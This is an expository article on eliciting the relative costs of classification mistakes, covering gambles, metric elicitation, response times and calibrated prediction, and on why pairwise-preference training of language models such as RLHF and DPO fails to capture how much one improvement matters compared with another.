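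If the expert can tell two totals apart only when they differ by at least 10%, the learner can determine only that this gap is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Comptron reaches that range with $k$ at about 20. A larger $k$ would not narrow it further, but it would help with small gaps. For a gap of 0.05, a 10% error is only 0.005, and reaching that precision takes a $k$ of several hundred.

Errors can also build up across cases. If the expert misjudges each case independently, some of the errors cancel, but the error in the total still grows with the square root of $k$. The difference the expert has to detect in the final rounds stays at about one largest gap. The number of repeats needed for a reliable majority in those rounds therefore grows roughly in proportion to $k$, so greater precision now takes substantial extra work. With copies of a single case, the errors don't cancel at all, since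 an expert who overestimates how sick one patient is will make the same error about all 32 copies.

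## What other feedback reveals the costs?

Weighing 32 patients against 16 is hard partly because the learner expresses a ratio as numbers of patients. A gamble can express the same ratio with one case on each side. The learner can ask whether a 5% chance of misreading a stop sign is worse than certainly misreading a postbox, instead of asking whether one misread stop sign is worse than twenty misread postboxes.

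### Choices between gambles

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to turn such choices into utilities. Give the best possible outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For any outcome in between, find the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected utility of

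$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0 = p,$$

so the outcome must have a utility of $p$ too.

Their theorem requires a person to rank all gambles consistently and to regard no outcome as infinitely better or worse than another. A preference between two gambles must also stay the same when both are mixed with the same chance of some third outcome. If these conditions hold, the utilities found in this way predict every choice the person makes between gambles, and they are unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

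The doctor in the opening section had costs of 0, 2, 10 and 28 for the four possible outcomes. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale, these become:

| Outcome | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient, not treated | 0 | 1 |
| Healthy patient, treated | 2 | 0.93 |
| Heart attack, treated | 10 | 0.64 |
| Heart attack, not treated | 28 | 0 |

A learner can recover the costs by asking the doctor about two gambles between a healthy, untreated patient and an untreated heart attack. The doctor is indifferent between a needless treatment and a gamble with a 7% chance of the heart attack, and between a treated heart attack and a gamble with a 36% chance of it. If a healthy, untreated patient has utility 1 and an untreated heart attack has utility 0, a needless treatment has utility 0.93 and a treated heart attack has utility 0.64. Treating a healthy patient therefore loses 0.07 and failing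 to treat a heart attack loses 0.64. The ratio is about 9, which gives a cost parameter $c$ of about 0.1, as before.

If each answer halves the range of possible probabilities, seven questions locate an indifference point to within one percentage point. A one-point error matters more when the gap is small. In the 7% figure, it changes the ratio from 9 to about 8 or 10.5.

A learner can also use gambles to compare mistakes in different cases. The $1/k$ limit on $k$-comparisons does not apply to gambles, because the learner can make a probability as small as it likes. Bhatia and colleagues note that choices between gambles are a special case of comparing whole decision rules. A rule's average utility is the expected utility of a gamble over the cases that might come up.

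People often react to a stated probability as if it were higher or lower, which is this method's weak point. Many would pay more to reduce a risk of death from 1% to zero than from 11% to 10%, which is inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. Suppose the doctor reacts to a 3% chance of an untreated heart attack as if it were 7%. The doctor will then refuse any gamble where the chance is above 3%, and the learner will conclude that a missed heart attack is 21 times as bad as a needless treatment, even if the doctor's other answer was accurate.

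Laidlaw and Russell point out that ordinary decisions under uncertainty are choices between gambles. A doctor who treats a patient at 20% risk has chosen one gamble over another without being asked to compare them. Unlike an interviewer, who can choose the probabilities, an observer is limited to the risks the patients happen to have.

### Comparing whole classifiers

A person can also reveal the costs by choosing between two classifiers that make different numbers of each type of mistake. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018) introduced this method, called *metric elicitation*, in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. The person compares two *confusion matrices*, tables that show how often each classifier was right or wrong about positive and negative cases, and picks the better one.

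Suppose the doctor with $c=0.1$ has patients whose risks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. For every 100 patients, treating everyone leads to 50 needless treatments and no missed heart attacks. Treating only those above 25% risk leads to about 28 needless treatments and three missed heart attacks. To this doctor, the missed heart attacks are as bad as 28 more needless treatments, so the total is equivalent to 56 needless treatments and the doctor prefers to treat everyone.

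As the risk threshold for treatment rises from 0, the doctor judges the results to be better until the threshold reaches $c$, and worse after that. The learner can therefore search for the threshold with the best results. It takes five evenly spaced thresholds, asks the doctor to compare each with the next, and keeps half of the range around the best one. The search goes as follows for this doctor, who always answers correctly.

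| Round | Range at the start | Best of the five thresholds | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 to 0.188 |
| 4 | 0.063 to 0.188 | 0.094 | 0.063 to 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.063 to 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.078 to 0.109 |

After 20 questions, the learner takes the midpoint of the last range, 0.094, as its estimate, which implies that a missed heart attack is 9.7 times as bad as a needless treatment. Four more questions would halve the range again. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of questions needed for a given precision by more than a constant factor.

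The method is efficient because it has to find only a single number. It assumes that every mistake of a given type has the same cost. If two classifiers each miss one sign in 100, their confusion matrices are identical, even if one missed a stop sign and the other a sign for a picnic area. Bhatia and colleagues observe that asking someone to compare two classifiers case by case would make that person do all the work of learning, since even a small image task might involve a million predictions. A confusion matrix reduces the comparison to a few numbers by omitting which cases each classifier gets wrong.

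Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two classifiers are almost equally good. Such answers are likely near the end of the search, because quality changes little around the best threshold. For the doctor above, moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.15 does as much harm as about 12 extra needless treatments per 1,000 patients. A doctor who doesn't notice a difference that small could estimate the threshold at 0.15, which gives a ratio of 5.7. The bound on the error in the weights grows with the square root of the smallest difference the person can reliably detect, so halving the bound requires detecting differences a quarter of the size.

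*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test with people. Ten volunteers aged 25 to 28, who reported at most some knowledge of healthcare, looked at charts of results per 100 patients and chose between systems for diagnosing breast cancer. The search used the same tolerance as in the table above, so it took five rounds of four questions.

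Six of the ten volunteers treated a missed cancer as six or seven times as bad as a false alarm. For the other four, the ratio ranged from a little under 2 to 31. Each volunteer then answered 15 more questions about randomly chosen pairs. The estimated costs predicted between 73% and 100% of each volunteer's answers, and more than 85% for nine of the ten. Ali and colleagues caution that they had no baseline. Many random pairs may have been so unequal that quite different costs would predict the same choices. The test data also covered only about 350 patients, so nearby thresholds could produce almost identical charts.

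More recently, *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to include considerations such as a model's price and speed as well as its accuracy. Its method quickly found the right trade-off on synthetic data but was not tested on people.

### Asking for the costs directly

The simplest approach is to ask people how much worse one mistake is than another. After the cancer task in Ali and colleagues' study, all ten volunteers could say which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems. They also wanted to know more about the financial and emotional consequences of each mistake, so some of their answers may have depended on guesses about those consequences.

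A rough estimate of the ratio is sometimes good enough. Suppose the doctor says that a missed heart attack is 20 times as bad as a needless treatment, when the true ratio is 9. The learner will use a threshold of 4.8% instead of 10%. If risks are spread evenly and the learner can apply any threshold, this does as much harm as about 14 extra needless treatments per 1,000 patients. But a learner with fewer options may need a more exact figure. In the earlier example of three clusters with risks of 90%, 2% and 15%, the best rule with a single cut-off depended on whether the ratio was above or below 10.8, so an answer of "about ten times" would be too imprecise to determine which rule is best.

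People can also rate each case separately, such as by saying whether they prefer one option slightly or clearly. If the ratings were accurate and everyone used the same scale, they would reveal the size of every gap with one question per case. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested such ratings on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers written by language models. They trained a model to score the answers so that stronger preferences corresponded to larger differences in score. Because one person's "clear" may be another's "slight", they compared each crowdworker's ratings only with that person's other ratings.

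The ratings improved the model's score on a separate benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.414$). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's reports of their own preferences are noisy, and that too few pairs had different ratings. The benchmark is also an indirect test, because it measures whether the model picks the better answer, not how accurately it estimates how much better that answer is. Real datasets do not contain the true gaps, so nobody can measure the accuracy of those estimates exactly.

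In the same experiment, agreement among the four people who had judged each pair worked better than their ratings, improving the score by 3.0 points. However, four people can all prefer an answer that is better by a single comma. Using agreement to measure gaps depends on the same kind of assumption about noise as using the frequency of an expert's errors.

Laidlaw and Russell raise another concern about asking people, the *description-experience gap*. People who read a description of a risk often choose differently from people who learned about the same risk through experience. In experiments with gambles, they tend to give rare outcomes too much weight after reading about them and too little after learning by trial. This is partly because people may never see a rare outcome in a small number of trials. If a doctor sends home 50 patients who each have a 0.5% risk of a heart attack, there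 is a 78% chance that none of them will have one.

For this reason, Laidlaw and Russell suggest that watching people make real decisions could reveal their preferences more accurately than asking about abstract comparisons. They offer no data on how much more accurate it would be for the costs of mistakes. Experience is also not always the better guide, because a doctor who has never seen a rare disaster may underestimate it.

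### What slow answers reveal

An expert's hesitation may show that two options are close in value. Psychologists often describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it clearly favors one of them. The evidence at time $\tau$ is

$$v\tau + B(\tau),$$

where $v$ is the utility gap and $B(\tau)$ is random noise. The person chooses the better option if this total reaches $b$ first, and the worse one if it reaches $-b$ first. A large gap carries the total to the boundary quickly. The model implies that

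$$P(\text{better}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

The formula for choices is the log-odds model described earlier. The table shows what times add to it when $b=1$.

| Utility gap $v$ | Share of choices for the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Choices are nearly the same for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 6, but the response times differ by a factor of two. We can combine choices and response times by scoring a choice of the better option as 1 and a choice of the worse one as −1. The average choice divided by the average response time then equals $v/b$.

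Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use this identity to estimate preferences. For utilities that are linear in known features, they prove that the error of the usual method, which uses only choices, grows exponentially with the size of the utilities, while the error of their method, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. Their method also did better in experiments, including one based on about 500,000 images, but they simulated all the response times from the model, so the experiments show only what is possible if people behave as the model assumes.

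Evidence from real people is mixed. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. For each participant, they fitted the drift-diffusion model to 100 choices and used it to predict another 40. The model's predictions were wrong about 6% of the time on average, and it did better than a model fitted to choices alone. Because this tested predictions of choices, it supports the estimated gaps only indirectly.

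In simulations, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as one that ignored response times. But it performed poorly with the crowdworkers' actual response times in MultiPref, possibly because they also had to rate and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision.

Even the time spent reading the options can distort the result. Suppose reading adds 0.5 to every time in the table. Dividing the average choice by the average time then gives about 1.2 for a gap of 3 and 1.5 for a gap of 6, so the second gap looks only 25% larger than the first instead of twice as large. A learner can subtract the reading time if it is the same for every case, but the time needed to read written answers depends on the text.

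A harder problem is that people may take longer over a decision because it matters. If a doctor demands twice as much evidence before making a dangerous choice, $b$ doubles, and a learner that assumes $b$ is unchanged will estimate half the true gap. People can also answer quickly when little is at stake. Most drivers recognize a postbox as quickly as a stop sign, because both are easy to see. The drift-diffusion model was originally developed for tasks like this, in which $v$ measures how clear a stimulus is. Response times reveal the costs of mistakes only if a decision is difficult because the options have similar value.

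Response times may be especially useful when the answers come from people with different preferences. Suppose half of a group prefers option A with a gap of 3, and the other half prefers option B with a gap of 1. With $b=1$, about 56% of their choices favor A, the same share as in a group whose members all prefer A with a gap of only 0.12. The average gap in favor of A is much larger in the divided group, at 1, but if each person answers once, the two groups are indistinguishable from their choices alone. Their average response times differ, at 0.55 for the divided group and almost exactly 1 for the united one.

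Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that choices and response times together identify the average preference of such a group, even if each member is anonymous and makes only one choice. The learner can estimate $b$ from how often people give very fast answers. But it must assume that $b$ is the same for everyone, so a group of hasty people would seem to care more than a group of careful ones. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concludes that models that adapt to a new person from a few examples cannot adapt to everyone from choices alone. Adding response times makes this possible if people follow the drift-diffusion model. Datasets for training language models do not usually include response times, although these would be easy to record.

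### Predicting outcomes first and setting the costs later

With records of outcomes, a designer can follow Elkan's advice to train a calibrated predictor first and apply the costs afterwards. A predictor is *calibrated* if 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk have heart attacks, and the same holds for every other risk it assigns. If a hospital later revises the costs, it can change its threshold without retraining the predictor.

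Suppose the predictor sorts patients into groups with risks of 2%, 8%, 20% and 60%. A hospital that considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as a needless treatment has $c=0.05$ and treats the top three groups. A hospital that considers it 9 times as bad treats the top two. We can't tell from the outcomes which policy is better, so someone still has to supply $c$, perhaps by answering 20 questions about error rates, as Ali and colleagues' volunteers did.

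Calibration does not guarantee good decisions. A predictor that gives every patient the average risk is calibrated, but a hospital that relied on it would have to treat everyone or no one. Even a crude rule based on heart rate might do better. An *omnipredictor* guarantees that, for each loss function in a given family, decisions based on its predictions are at least nearly as good as those of the best rule for that loss function in a given class.

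For yes-or-no decisions with a fixed cost table, a stronger form of calibration is enough. For every rule $f$ in the class, the predictor must be calibrated both among the patients $f$ would treat and among those it would not. Consider all the patients with a predicted risk of $v$. A share $v$ of those treated by $f$ have heart attacks, and so does a share $v$ of the rest. The average cost of $f$ for these patients is therefore a mixture of

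$$c(1-v)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-c)v,$$

the costs of treating and not treating. The hospital picks whichever is smaller, so $f$ cannot do better. This is true for every $v$ and every $c$, so hospitals with different costs can all use the same predictor.

The resulting decision rule does not have to belong to the class it competes with. This helps if the class was limited only by what the designer knew how to train. But if the limit applies to the rule in use, for example because nurses must apply a single cut-off by hand, the learner still needs the costs before it can choose a rule.

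Outcome data can sometimes make $c$ unnecessary. In the earlier example, a hospital has 30 beds for the 50 patients whom a specialist would admit to intensive care. If the hospital can predict how likely each patient is to need intensive care, and the costs are the same for everyone, the gap for each patient is $q(x)-c$. The hospital should admit the 30 patients with the highest probabilities, whatever $c$ is. If the stakes differ between patients, this ranking can be wrong, and outcome data alone will not correct it.

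Some tasks have no outcome to record. Later tests can confirm a heart attack, but no test can show which of two essays was better. In other tasks, the expert's decisions may prevent some outcomes from being observed. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned for trial.

### How the methods compare

In the table, "burden" means the effort people must make beyond their normal work. The row on several cases refers to the $k$-comparisons in the previous section.

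| Method | Burden | What it can identify | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | About seven choices per outcome for a precision of one percentage point | The utility of each outcome, apart from the zero point and unit | People take stated probabilities at face value |
| Comparisons across several cases | About $1+\log_2 k$ questions per case | Each gap as a fraction of the largest, to within $2/k$ | Utilities add up across cases |
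| Comparisons of error rates | About 20 choices in total | The cost parameter $c$ | All mistakes of the same type have the same cost |
| Stated costs and ratings | One number or rating per mistake | Every gap, if the answers are accurate | People can judge the size of a gap and use a consistent scale |
| Response times | None | Relative sizes of gaps, after averaging many answers | Speed depends on the gap, not on reading time or caution |
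| Outcome data | None if outcomes are already on record | The probability $q(x)$, but not the costs | The recorded outcomes are representative |

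## Does the same limit hold for language models trained on human preferences?

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. Each choice is a 1-comparison, so it shows which answer is better but not by how much. The limit therefore applies whenever a model can't give the best answer to every prompt, unless something else, such as how consistently people choose, reveals how strong their preferences are.

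### How one prompt competes with another

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers then train it on example answers, again by having it predict each token from the ones before it. The loss for each token depends only on the probability the model gave it, so giving 10% to the correct dose of a drug adds the same loss as giving 10% to a well-chosen adjective.

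The next stage uses choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Labelers pick the better of two answers to a prompt $x$. A separate *reward model* learns to give each answer $y$ a score $r(x,y)$ that predicts these choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize the average score across prompts, minus a penalty for moving far from the original model. A popular alternative, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model.

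Because the developer maximizes an average, one point of score on a medical question counts as much as one point on a poem. This matters when improving one answer makes another worse. All prompts share the same parameters, and the penalty limits how far these can move, so the model may be unable to give the best answer to every prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, tests for such trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 held-out pairs of answers during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. Because the model did not train on these pairs, some of the increases may be ordinary generalization errors.

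### Two developers who agree on every prompt

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can use human preference comparisons to find the most preferred model for every set of models and every preference. They treat the preference as the developer's, so the result does not depend on disagreement between labelers.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question, model B writes the better poem, and the models are otherwise identical. Two developers would label every pair of answers the same way, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers model A, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers model B. An algorithm given only these labels must choose the same model for both, so one developer gets the model they like less. This is the argument from the traffic example, with models in place of decision rules.

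Whitfill and Slocum also show exactly which information is missing. Two scoring functions rank all models in the same order exactly when

$$r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$$

for some positive number $a$ and some function $b$. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing, because it raises every model's total equally. But the multiplier $a$ has to be the same for all prompts, and this common scale is what comparisons within a prompt leave out.

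The theorem rules out a guarantee of finding the best model, but it doesn't show how much utility a developer loses. It also assumes that labelers never make random errors.

### Can inconsistent choices reveal the missing scale?

Reward models do produce scores that a developer can average across prompts. Their scale comes from the *Bradley–Terry model*, which is the log-odds model described earlier with $\beta=1$ and the difference in score as the utility gap. Under this model, people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1, and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. If the model is right, the two developers above would make errors at different rates, and their labels would eventually distinguish them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that enough repeated choices by one person would then reveal that person's utilities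 up to an additive constant.

Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people choose one answer over another can badly misrepresent how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model would therefore treat these two improvements as equally large.

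They also point out that real datasets usually contain only one choice for each pair of answers. This objection is weaker, because a reward model can combine evidence from many similar pairs. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a Bradley–Terry model can learn a significant amount about how strong preferences are from simple choices. But Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers collect several labels for a pair and keep only the majority's choice, which discards how often each answer was chosen.

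The Bradley–Terry model uses a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, to describe random variation in judgments of a single pair of answers. It does not restrict how the true differences in value vary from pair to pair, and Gölz and colleagues combine it with any distribution of utilities between 0 and 1. For example, if the better answer in every pair were better by exactly 1, the model would predict that labelers choose it 73% of the time, even though the true differences have no spread. A further objection from Whitfill and Slocum therefore fails. They claim that under the model, the values of improvements should follow a logistic distribution across the pairs in a dataset. When they asked labelers to value improvements, they found a more peaked distribution with thinner tails, which they count as evidence against the model. To test the model properly, researchers would need to ask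 many people about the same pair and check whether their choice frequencies match the values they state.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum collected those values by asking labelers for their *willingness to pay*, the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Economists often measure how much people value something this way. An improvement worth 5 dollars should count five times as much as one worth 1 dollar, even if the two concern different prompts.

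Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgments about answers from two existing datasets. They reported that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than just choosing an answer. One high value, 6.34, was for a question about common data structures, where one answer explained several of them and the other was only a spreadsheet error message. A low value, 0.13, was for two accurate definitions of "nuclear family", one more formal and informative than the other.

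Their training method, *cardinal DPO* (CDPO), fits differences in score to the stated amounts by minimizing

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i,y'_i)-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2,$$

where $w_i$ is what the labeler would pay to get $y'_i$ instead of $y_i$. They prove that a version with a separate reward model finds the most preferred available model, given enough data. The proof assumes that the data cover every prompt and answer, and that the stated amounts equal the true differences in utility.

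Real labels are much less accurate. On a small set of shared examples, labelers agreed about 67% of the time. The payments were also hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between hypothetical and real payments. To put the labelers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. If one labeler received more important prompts, this scaling would remove a real difference. Labelers also stated what an answer was worth to them, which may be little if someone else would have to live with bad medical advice.

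The amounts contain information that choices alone did not provide. On held-out pairs, CDPO's squared error in predicting the stated amounts was about 56% smaller than DPO's. The comparison favors CDPO because only CDPO was trained to predict the amounts.

### Does training on the stated values help?

One experiment tested whether the values of separate improvements predict a choice between whole models. Labelers stated their choices and payments for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts, so the overall question was in effect a 3-comparison. Whitfill and Slocum used the answer only to evaluate the two training methods. A method succeeded if it favored a model that the labeler considered at least as good as the other. CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 trials and DPO in 83.3%.

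The methods favored different models in only 48 trials. Judging by the published percentages, labelers were indifferent in 12 of these, and CDPO was right in 32 of the other 36. This is fairly good evidence that the stated values can be added up, at least across three prompts. It also suggests that choices alone are often enough, since DPO succeeded in more than four-fifths of the trials. CDPO's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

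A simulation tested both methods in full training of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using a scoring model instead of people. CDPO received the exact difference between the scores of two answers, while DPO received only which score was higher. CDPO raised the average score by about 50% more than DPO did, and raised it more in 2,000 training steps than DPO did in 14,000. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with a small difference in score, but CDPO did better on pairs with a large one.

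No person could state differences so exactly. The simulation also put DPO at a disadvantage by removing all errors from the choices, because the Bradley–Terry model uses errors to infer the strength of a preference. Whitfill and Slocum had fine-tuned the scoring model on their own willingness-to-pay data, so it was not an independent standard.

They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the real labels. The first five rows of the table show how often the trained model ranked two held-out answers in the same order as the labeler had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, rated the importance of each difference and classified it as substance or style. The last row shows wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

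| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, weighted equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by rated importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard wins | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better than DPO where more was at stake and worse on style, as expected from a method that puts more weight on serious mistakes. But overall, neither method did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The results also changed a lot with the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Across three settings, CDPO's accuracy on equally weighted pairs was 34%, 52% and 65%, against 34%, 51% and 50% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these results. Arena-Hard also counts every win equally, so it doesn't directly measure whether a model avoids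 the most serious mistakes.

No independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. A 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, and the benefit of stated values could be smaller for a larger model, because training it may involve fewer trade-offs between prompts.

### When rankings hide a good compromise

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) uses a simplified model of training to determine how much utility a developer can lose by relying on comparisons. It assumes that a language model already contains a set of strategies for answering prompts, which the paper calls circuits, and that further training changes only which strategy is used for which prompt. The language model sorts prompts into a limited number of categories and must treat all prompts in a category the same way.

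They compare this to an election in which the prompts are voters and the strategies are candidates. Each prompt's ballot ranks the strategies by how well they answer it. Suppose the model cannot distinguish three prompts and must use one strategy for all of them. The utilities below are invented but follow the pattern of an example by Zhao and colleagues.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
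|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3 |

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that here gives a strategy two points for each prompt on which it is best and one point for each on which it is second. Halpern and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if the data are unlimited and the scores can take any value. Standard training would therefore select the direct strategy, although the careful one has the highest total utility.

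A different way of counting can't reliably fix this. If the careful strategy had a utility of only 0.1 on every prompt, all the rankings would be the same, but the direct strategy would be the best choice.

Zhao and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot guarantee even an *approximately optimal* result, meaning one that achieves at least some constant fraction of the best possible average utility. For any pretrained model and training algorithm, there is a utility function under which the best achievable model has on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ times the average utility of the trained one, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, as long as prompts vastly outnumber both the strategies and the categories.

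The proof can be illustrated with 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts, all in one category. Each group has a different favorite strategy. Whatever the algorithm does, it must use at least one of these ten favorites no more than a tenth of the time. Suppose that the group with this favorite gets a utility of nearly 1 from it and nearly 0 from everything else, while all other prompts get about 0.01 from every strategy. Tiny differences in utility can then produce any rankings, so the comparisons do not reveal which group has the most at stake. Using the neglected strategy everywhere would give an average utility of

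$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109.$$

The algorithm gets at most about $0.1\times0.1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$, less than a fifth as much. With more strategies and more groups, this fraction can be arbitrarily small.

This is a worst-case result because the proof uses the least favorable utilities for each algorithm. The proof also applies only when the model has trouble distinguishing prompts with very different requirements, but a real model can usually distinguish a medical question from a request for a poem.

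Random errors in people's choices do not necessarily reveal how much a prompt matters. Suppose people choose between two answers with utilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and pick the first with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$. This is a Bradley–Terry model in which the scores are the logarithms of the utilities. People would choose the better answer 90% of the time on a prompt where the utilities were 0.9 and 0.1, and also on one where they were 0.009 and 0.001. The frequencies reveal the ratio between the two utilities but not how much either prompt matters. Zhao and colleagues prove that the possible loss then grows in proportion to $m$.

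A small amount of direct information about utility could prevent most of the loss. Zhao and colleagues cite a result that, in an ordinary election with $m$ candidates, a number of questions about utility proportional to $(\log m)^2$ is enough to guarantee a constant fraction of the best possible utility. They suggest that labelers could flag especially poor answers or say how strongly they hold a particular preference.

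### Why reasoning may suffer

Zhao and colleagues use the idea of a compromise to explain why training on choices seems to teach step-by-step reasoning less well than it teaches models to follow instructions. Models that reason well often *backtrack*, meaning they stop to check and revise earlier steps. In answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, they found that most backtracking corrected no error. Backtracking makes answers longer, but it can fix an answer when an earlier step is wrong. Like the careful strategy in the table, it may do slightly worse on many prompts and much better on a few.

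To test part of this explanation, Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct answers to the same questions, one that backtracked and one direct answer that did not. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the labeler. With standard instructions, it chose the direct answer 78% of the time on math problems, against 22% for the one that backtracked, and 52% of the time on LiveBench questions, against 41%. With brief instructions, it chose the direct answer 94% of the time on math problems and 70% on LiveBench questions. It still usually preferred the direct answer when the comparison used the shortest correct answer of each kind.

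Preferring the direct answer is reasonable when both answers are correct, but the same preference would be harmful if applied to problems where checking prevents a mistake. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on these choices or ask human labelers, so the experiment supports one step of the explanation but does not establish how much using comparisons limits reasoning.

### When users disagree with one another

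A separate line of research studies comparisons from people with different utilities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equal-sized groups of people who read summaries.

| Group | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
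| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but DPO favors it because it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the average utility from anonymous choices. They also show that knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to improve DPO.

Gölz and colleagues calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1 and the same reliability $\beta$. The *distortion* of a training method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. If each person makes only one choice, the worst-case distortion of every method is at least

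$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=5$, a person facing the largest possible utility gap chooses correctly more than 99% of the time, yet the bound on distortion is about 2.5. *Nash learning from human feedback*, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, matches this bound. The worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when the model must stay close to the original.

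This problem differs from not knowing one person's costs. Gölz and colleagues analyze one prompt at a time and assume the model can do whatever is best for each. The loss they describe would disappear if one person made all the choices and answered often enough. The difficulty in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem comes from combining prompts, and it arises even with a single person who never makes a mistake. A model built for one user could therefore still fix the wrong mistakes.

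### What current training data record

Some datasets record the strength of a preference as well as the choice. For example, labelers for the language model Llama 3 marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the developers then merged the top two grades and discarded the rest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that graded labels are becoming more common, but that most training methods use them through rules of thumb, such as requiring a larger difference in score for a stronger preference. The paper's method predicts the grade directly, and its prediction is within one level of the correct grade about 85% of the time on held-out data.

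A grade such as "slightly better" reveals the relative costs of mistakes only if it means the same thing on every prompt. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats a "strong" preference as a utility gap above a fixed threshold, which would make grades comparable between a medical question and a poem. But labelers may call one poem much better than another just because the difference is obvious. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labelers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer. Under that definition, an answer that only corrects an obvious spelling mistake would get a very high grade, because almost everyone would prefer it.

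Developers also have a good reason to keep collecting simple choices. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) finds that producing a fine-grained ranking takes much less data with comparisons than with ratings on a scale of a few levels. This advantage applies to finding the order of items, not the distances between them. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, an August 2026 survey that has not been peer-reviewed, describes research on richer feedback as fragmented, with unclear links between feedback type, training method and evaluation.

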